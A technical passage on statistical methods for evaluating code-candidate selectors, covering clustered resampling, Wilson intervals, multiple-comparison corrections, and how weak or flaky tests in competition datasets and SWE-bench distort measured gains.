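When resampling, an evaluator should keep all the results for a task together, as Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends for repeated runs. If an evaluator tested a selector on ten draws of candidates per task and treated the 1,640 results as independent, the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. The same problem arises when a benchmark contains translations of each task. On a set of mathematics questions in several languages, Miller found that grouping the translations made the standard error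 1.9 times as large. For a version of HumanEval in five programming languages, the evaluator should resample 164 groups of five, not 820 separate tasks. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports paired comparisons and this kind of grouping.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

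A selector that solves 162 of 164 tasks shows the problem. The usual formula gives an interval from 97.1% to 100.5%, which is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same selector, it runs from 95.7% to 99.7%.

Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below a few hundred and deliberately set no exact limit. HumanEval+ falls between the two. In a paired comparison, the number of tasks with different results matters more than the benchmark's size. If those tasks split 12 to 6, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.16 instead of the exact 0.24. The exact test is safer for single picks. For intervals on small paired samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian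 method because the other methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow.

### Tasks, candidates, tests and training seeds

A selector's measured gain would change if the evaluator used other tasks, sampled new candidates or had a model write new tests. For a reward model, it would also change with the *training seed*, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples. Each source of variation calls for a different kind of repetition:

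| Source | What to repeat | Do more tasks reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The evaluation, with other tasks | Yes |
| Sampled candidates | Sampling a new pool for every task | Yes |
| Generated tests | Writing new tests for every task | Yes |
| Training seed | Training the reward model again | Not reliably |

Candidates and tests vary separately for each task, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out across a benchmark. A training seed can make the reward model better or worse on many tasks at once, and adding more tasks doesn't remove that error. An evaluator can ignore the seed when testing one particular reward model, but needs several seeds to show that a training method works.

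Miller shows how far repetition can help. If the evaluator repeats the sampling K times per task and averages the results,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

For example, if the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance within a task averages 1/6. Two repetitions then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repetitions can help paired comparisons more. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website that accompanies Wang's paper, the typical standard error of a difference between models on SWE-bench Verified is 1.9 points. The choice of tasks alone would produce a standard error of only 0.22 points.

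Published error bars often cover only some of these sources. For the curves in the CodeRM study, Ma and colleagues saved 200 programs and 100 generated tests per HumanEval+ task and resampled from them 100 times. Averaging over the resamples reduces the error from drawing a lucky or unlucky set of programs and tests, but not the error from having only 164 tasks. The study's main results have no error bars. Its largest HumanEval+ gain over random choice, 18.4 points, amounts to 30 tasks, which would be significant in a paired test of single picks no matter how many tasks had different results. The 3.4-point gain for GPT-4o-mini's programs amounts to fewer than six tasks.

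Orlanski and colleagues trained each reward model with six seeds and report 95% intervals with a median width of 1.48 points. These intervals show how much the results might change after retraining, but not how much they might change on other tasks. For a score of 90% on HumanEval, an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks could be about 9 points wide. Orlanski and colleagues also filtered programs with different random sets of ten tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed typically varied by 4 to 5 points within a problem.

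*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover and how they calculated the bars. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variance and estimate the difficulty of each task.

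### Counting the tasks in play

Selectors can differ only on tasks that have both correct and wrong candidates, called tasks *in play*. With strong models on HumanEval+, few tasks may be in play, and the size of the benchmark then overstates how much evidence there is.

Suppose all candidates are correct on 120 of the 164 tasks and none are on 14, so the choice of candidate matters on only 30. Leaving out the other 134 tasks makes a selector's lead larger in percentage points but doesn't change the exact test's p-value, which depends only on tasks where one selector succeeds and the other fails. If the choice mattered on only five tasks, even winning all five would give a p-value of 0.06, so the comparison could never produce a significant result.

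A report can give these counts in one sentence: "Of 164 tasks, 30 were in play; A alone was right on 12, B alone on 6, and they had the same result on the other 12." The number in play depends on the candidates and the judging tests, so the report should give separate counts for each value of k and for the base and plus tests. Greedy decoding is an exception because its program is not one of the candidates, so a selector can win or lose against it on any task.

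The evaluator can also estimate in advance how small a difference a benchmark can detect. By Miller's method, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If two selectors have different results on 11% of tasks, as in the example of 12 and 6, this difference is about 7 points on HumanEval+ and 5 on MBPP+. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 950 tasks.

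### Many selectors and many settings

A 5% significance level allows an average of one false alarm in 20 comparisons of equally good selectors. An evaluator who compares a new selector with four others at three values of k on two benchmarks makes 24 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. Trying several temperatures would raise it further. Comparisons that share tasks and candidates are not independent, which usually lowers the chance but leaves it well above 5%.

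Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. When six real models were compared on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ significantly before correction and three after it.

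With 24 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24, or about 0.002. A selector that loses no tasks would need to win at least ten to meet it, a lead of 6.1 points on HumanEval+. The *Holm correction* is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by naming one main comparison, including its baseline, value of k and benchmark, before they see any results. That comparison needs no correction, and the others can serve as supporting evidence. Picking the best value of k after seeing the results, as AceCoder does in one row, counts as making several comparisons even if the table shows only one.

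An evaluator can also strengthen a result by combining several benchmarks instead of picking the best one. Wang suggests dividing each difference by its standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number. A selector with z-scores of 1.4 on HumanEval+ and 1.6 on MBPP+ is not significantly better on either, but its combined score is 3.0/√2 = 2.1, which gives a p-value of 0.03. This works because the two benchmarks have different tasks. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share all their tasks, so combining their z-scores this way would count much of the same evidence twice.

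## Competition problems and repository repairs

HumanEval and MBPP tasks require short functions, and strong models do well enough on them that a selector can improve the results only slightly. A selector has more room to improve results on competition problems and repairs to real software projects, but good tests for judging these are harder to write. Competition programs must also finish within a time limit, and a repair must work with a large existing codebase.

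### Wrong and slow programs in competition datasets

Programming contests judge each program with hidden tests, and datasets copied from contest websites often lack some of them. Codeforces, for example, truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the largest inputs are missing.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, measured how many wrong programs such datasets accept. Their system could sample millions of programs per problem, of which it submitted at most ten. With so many samples, even a rare kind of false positive is likely to appear. From each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each.

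| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

To add tests to CodeContests, Li and colleagues made small changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all expected the same output, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass that second kind. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new tests and how much from dropping problems.

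The percentages are rough because each row covers 50 programs. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 74% for the original CodeContests tests and from 1% to 13% for the final ones, so the final tests are clearly better, but their exact error rate is uncertain. The 30% for HumanEval comes from a weak model with 200 attempts per task. Reading one program per solved task also gives hard tasks, where most passing programs may be wrong, as much weight as easy ones. The figure would probably be much lower for a strong model's first attempts.

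The last column includes *slow positives*, programs that give correct answers but would exceed the contest's time or memory limit on large inputs. Suppose a problem allows lists of up to 100,000 numbers and a program compares every pair. It makes 45 comparisons for a list of ten numbers and about five billion for the longest list. Tests with short lists can't distinguish this program from a fast one. In the final version of CodeContests, 42% of the programs that Li and colleagues read were slow positives, probably because small changes to short inputs produce more short inputs.

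Slow positives also affect selectors. A language model that writes out a test input in full will seldom produce a list of 100,000 numbers, so a selector that uses such tests can't tell fast programs from slow ones. If it picks a slow program, that program fails when the judging tests include large inputs but gets full credit when they don't.

### OJBench and LiveCodeBench

*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of missing tests by using contests whose organisers had released all their tests. It has 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the ICPC, a university contest, with an average of 32 tests per problem. Wang and colleagues checked the tests with contestants' correct programs. They left out problems with several valid answers, because judging those requires special software that is often unavailable.

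Scores fell for every model when more tests were added, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program has to pass every test, so adding tests can never raise a score, but the drops show that even strong models wrote incorrect programs that would have passed a small test suite.

The programming language matters on these problems because of the time limits. With one attempt per problem, o4-mini solved 33.3% in Python and 46.1% in C++, which runs faster. If a pool mixes the two languages, a selector could gain accuracy just by preferring C++. An evaluator should use one language or report results for each separately.

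LiveCodeBench uses newer contest problems, but the official tests for many of them are private. Its developers therefore had language models write programs that generate inputs, and used a correct solution to compute the outputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written programs that had passed these tests to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's own tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

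*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives LiveCodeBench a much lower false-positive rate, 6.5% "in a sample of 101 examples", and credits the figure to Ma and colleagues. The main text of their 2025 paper doesn't contain it. It can't be a share of 101 programs, since six would be 5.9% and seven would be 6.9%. Ma and colleagues compared test suites on 101 problems from the contest site AtCoder, so the 6.5% may be an average over those problems. Evaluators should not use it as LiveCodeBench's false-positive rate without knowing how it was calculated.

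On the AtCoder problems, LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.9% of the wrong programs that human contestants had submitted. Ma and colleagues had a language model analyse contestants' correct and incorrect programs to build a stronger suite, CodeCompass, which caught 93.4%. Judging with CodeCompass lowered the models' average pass rate by 9.6% in relative terms, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places in the ranking.

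The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how often the model is right. If the tests miss 21% of wrong programs and accept every correct one, that share is 12% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 1% for one that is right 95% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that human errors were more varied than models' errors and harder for such tests to catch, so LiveCodeBench's tests may miss a smaller share of a model's mistakes than of a contestant's.

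*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests how well models repair programs with planted bugs. LeetCode rejected only 4 of the 216 repaired programs (1.9%) that had passed the tests taken from LiveCodeBench. This low rate doesn't apply to programs written from scratch, because a repair starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes. The four rejected repairs tended to contain more unnecessary changes than the accepted ones.

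Better generated tests could make more recent problems usable for judging. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a method whose tests agreed with the official verdicts more than 91% of the time on 7,538 problems, compared with 72% to 81% for earlier methods. The remaining disagreement of up to 9% combines false positives and false negatives, and could still be larger than the difference between two selectors.

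### How many tests are enough

Adding random tests eventually stops helping, because many of them catch the same bugs. Ma and colleagues treat n tests as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching a wrong program. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so the share of wrong programs caught levels off at about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

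where p is the average chance that one test catches a wrong program. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%, however many tests the evaluator adds. In their experiments, 100 random tests per problem caught 82.9% of wrong programs, while 50 tests designed with the help of contestants' programs caught 93.8%.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use a table of tests and wrong programs to derive a limit on the number of tests needed. In their example, 1 means the program fails the test and 0 means it passes.

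| Wrong program | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *rank* of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 3, because t₃ is the sum of t₁ and t₂. Luo and colleagues argue that a suite never needs more tests than the rank to separate all the error patterns in the table.

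The same number of tests is also enough to reject every wrong program. If a program in the table passes t₁, t₂ and t₄, it has a 0 in each of those columns. Every other column is a weighted sum of these three, so the program has a 0 there too and passes the whole suite. Any program in the table that fails a test therefore fails one of these three. Sometimes fewer tests are enough. In this table, t₃ and t₄ reject all four programs, although they can't tell w₁ from w₂.

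The limit applies only to the programs already in the table. Suppose a selector picks a new wrong program that fails only t₃. A suite of t₁, t₂ and t₄, which leaves out t₃ because it seemed redundant, would accept this program. Adding the program to the table raises the rank to 4. The reduced version of HumanEval+ has the same weakness. An evaluator can use the rank to save time when comparing test suites on known programs, but should use the full suite to judge a selector.

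Luo and colleagues used the rank to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test-writing methods. It has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, chosen so that their patterns of failed tests overlap as little as possible. The best combination of model and method rejected 63.0% of the wrong programs. In a trial on 100 problems, one method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in an unfiltered collection but just over half of those in TC-Bench. Its score on the unfiltered collection was high because it caught the common errors, even though it missed rarer ones. The 63.0% shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary wrong candidates that tests would catch, because TC-Bench leaves out many that are easy to catch.

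Methods that used a correct program to compute the expected outputs rejected up to 63.0% of the wrong programs, while methods without one rejected at most 36.0%. An evaluator usually has a reference solution and a selector doesn't, so the evaluator's tests can be much stronger than those a selector generates for itself.

### How SWE-bench judges a repair

Each SWE-bench task gives a model an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to resolve the issue. The project's developers have already resolved it with their own patch, and usually added or changed tests at the same time.

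The benchmark counts the model's patch as correct only if it passes two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' repair, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after that repair, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

A selector may run the project's existing tests, as Anthropic's procedure for Claude 4 did, because a real user would have them too. The tests that the developers added with their repair must stay hidden until judging. A selector can also write its own tests, but it has to base them on the issue and the old code.

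Developers write these tests to check their own repairs, so the tests may miss mistakes in other repairs. In one issue from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function needed to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both the x and y data. One model's patch removed missing values from each list separately. It passed the original test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values, because the lists then had different lengths.

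### How many accepted repairs were wrong

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench and ran them on both the developers' and the models' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and tests to decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and in 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

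*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched for weak tests more aggressively. The system first adds tests for code that is relevant to the repair but that the existing tests never run. A language model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and the system adds tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Study | Tasks | Accepted patches rerun | Rejected by the new tests |
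|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 23 in SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| UTBoost | 26 in SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| SWE-ABS | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The UTBoost percentages cover only tasks that the researchers had already found to have weak tests, while the SWE-ABS percentage covers the accepted patches of 30 leading coding agents on the whole benchmark. UTBoost also found errors in the software that reads test results from the log. For example, when the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, the software mistook a comment for the test's name. Together, the new tests and the corrected software exposed 345 wrong patches and changed 18 of 44 ranks on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard.

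With the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4%. The study reports 30 rank changes among the 30 agents. Some reordering was likely, because only 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, had separated the original top five. The average fall of 14.6 points is stronger evidence than the reordering that the original tests were too lenient.

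Some rejected patches may be correct. In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it on. The developers' patch did, and without this step a password stored as a number would cause an error. But the SWE-ABS paper summarises the request as reorganising the code, with no mention of such passwords, so reviewers might disagree about whether the 25 patches should fail. The 19.8% is therefore best read as the share that stricter tests reject.

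These errors could change the measured gain of a selector. In the SWE-RM study, the original tests accepted 51.6% of single attempts and 62.0% of the reward model's picks, a gain of 10.4 points. Suppose that 20% of the accepted single attempts were wrong, which would leave 41.3% correct. The true gain would then depend on how many of the reward model's accepted picks were wrong:

| Wrong programs among the accepted picks | True accuracy of the picks | True gain |
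|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52.7% | 11.4 points |
| 20% | 49.6% | 8.3 points |
| 25% | 46.5% | 5.2 points |

Rerunning the saved patches on the stronger tests would show which row is closest, and reading some of the patches would also help. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traces 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. A selector that favours patches with many extra changes may therefore do worse than its score suggests. The study also recommends running all of a project's functional tests by default.

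Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a 150-task sample from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent passed the original tests on only 45.9% of tasks.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct repairs, often because they require a detail missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI had 93 developers screen SWE-bench for such tests when it created SWE-bench Verified, but its later review of Verified still found many.

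These over-specific tests can make a good selector look harmful. Suppose a model writes ten patches for one issue. Six are correct, but only two of those use the error message that the test requires. A selector that compares the patches' behaviour picks one of the other four correct patches, because they form the largest matching group. A random pick would be correct 60% of the time, so the selector's true gain is 40 points. By the tests, however, the selector scores 0% and random choice scores 20%, an apparent loss of 20 points. A selector that had memorised the developers' patch would score 100%.

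*Flaky tests*, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program, cause a more random error. If a task has 100 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch passes them all only 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. If the tests reject 10% of correct patches at random and accept no wrong ones, they also shrink a true gain of 20 points to a measured 18.

Flaky tests also create headroom that no selector can recover. Suppose all eight candidates for a task are correct and each independently has a 90% chance of passing. Any selector that hasn't seen the results, including random choice, scores 90% on average. Pass@8 is almost 100%, because at least one of the eight is nearly certain to pass. The selector therefore appears to miss a 10-point gain, although it could not have made a better choice.

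Repeated runs can find many flaky tests. The software released with *Precise Debugging Benchmark* can generate extra tests and keeps only those that the reference solution passes every time. The reference solution also passes over-specific tests every time, so finding those requires other correct programs. SWE-ABS uses a language model to write variants of the developers' patch, and three models decide by majority vote whether each variant is equivalent. It then loosens tests that reject equivalent variants. The models can be wrong about equivalence, so this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

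For competition problems, researchers can also check tests with contestants' accepted programs. Luo and colleagues found that slow correct programs timed out on demanding tests, which led them to discard valid tests as faulty. They therefore checked each problem's tests with eight of the fastest correct programs.

### Which benchmarks to add

The table compares the main options for judging selectors. The headroom figures come from models of different strengths, so they show only that there is room for improvement.

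| Benchmark | Test quality | Headroom or best score | Age of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OJBench | Organisers' full tests | 15 points for o4-mini with eight programs | Fixed set, released in 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench | Misses about a fifth of contestants' wrong programs | 12 points for Qwen3.6-35B with five programs | Regular additions of new problems |
| CodeCompass | Misses about 7% of contestants' wrong programs | Lower scores than LiveCodeBench on shared problems | 270 problems since June 2024 |
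| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS tests | Stricter than the original, but may reject some correct patches | Best agent at 65.4% in March 2026 | Fixed set, released in 2024 |
| SWE-bench Pro | About as weak as the original Verified tests | Best agent at 45.9% in March 2026 | Fixed set, released in 2025 |

OJBench is the best single supplement to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ because its tests come from the contest organisers and many of its problems are hard. However, it is small. When o4-mini wrote eight Python programs for each problem, only 48.7% of the problems had at least one correct program, so the choice of program could matter on at most 113 of them. Stronger models will solve more problems but may leave fewer with a mix of correct and wrong programs.

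The evaluator also has to keep OJBench's test inputs away from the selector. In their study of the agentic verifier, Ma and colleagues found that selectors that choose by agreement made much better choices on USA Computing Olympiad problems with 16 official inputs than with 64 random ones.

LiveCodeBench helps rule out memorised solutions because an evaluator can limit the evaluation to problems published after the models' training data ends. CodeCompass has better tests, but its problems are getting older. For either benchmark, an evaluator could estimate how many of the selectors' accepted picks are false positives by submitting a sample of them to the contest site's own judge.

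SWE-bench is worth the extra work for selectors meant for software repair. An evaluator should report the gain on both the original and the SWE-ABS tests, and read some of the patches that pass one set but fail the other. Neither version can replace HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for selectors of short functions, because a repair also depends on finding the right part of a large project to change.

The main argument for keeping the older benchmarks is that they take less time and computation. Judging repairs is slow, and UTBoost used 300 hours on cloud servers to do it. For competition problems, writing the candidates can take more computation than testing them. Wang and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, so writing 64 candidates for every OJBench problem could take up to 950 million tokens in total. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ remain practical for early experiments with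 small models, and an evaluator can save the harder benchmarks for the few selectors that do well on these two.
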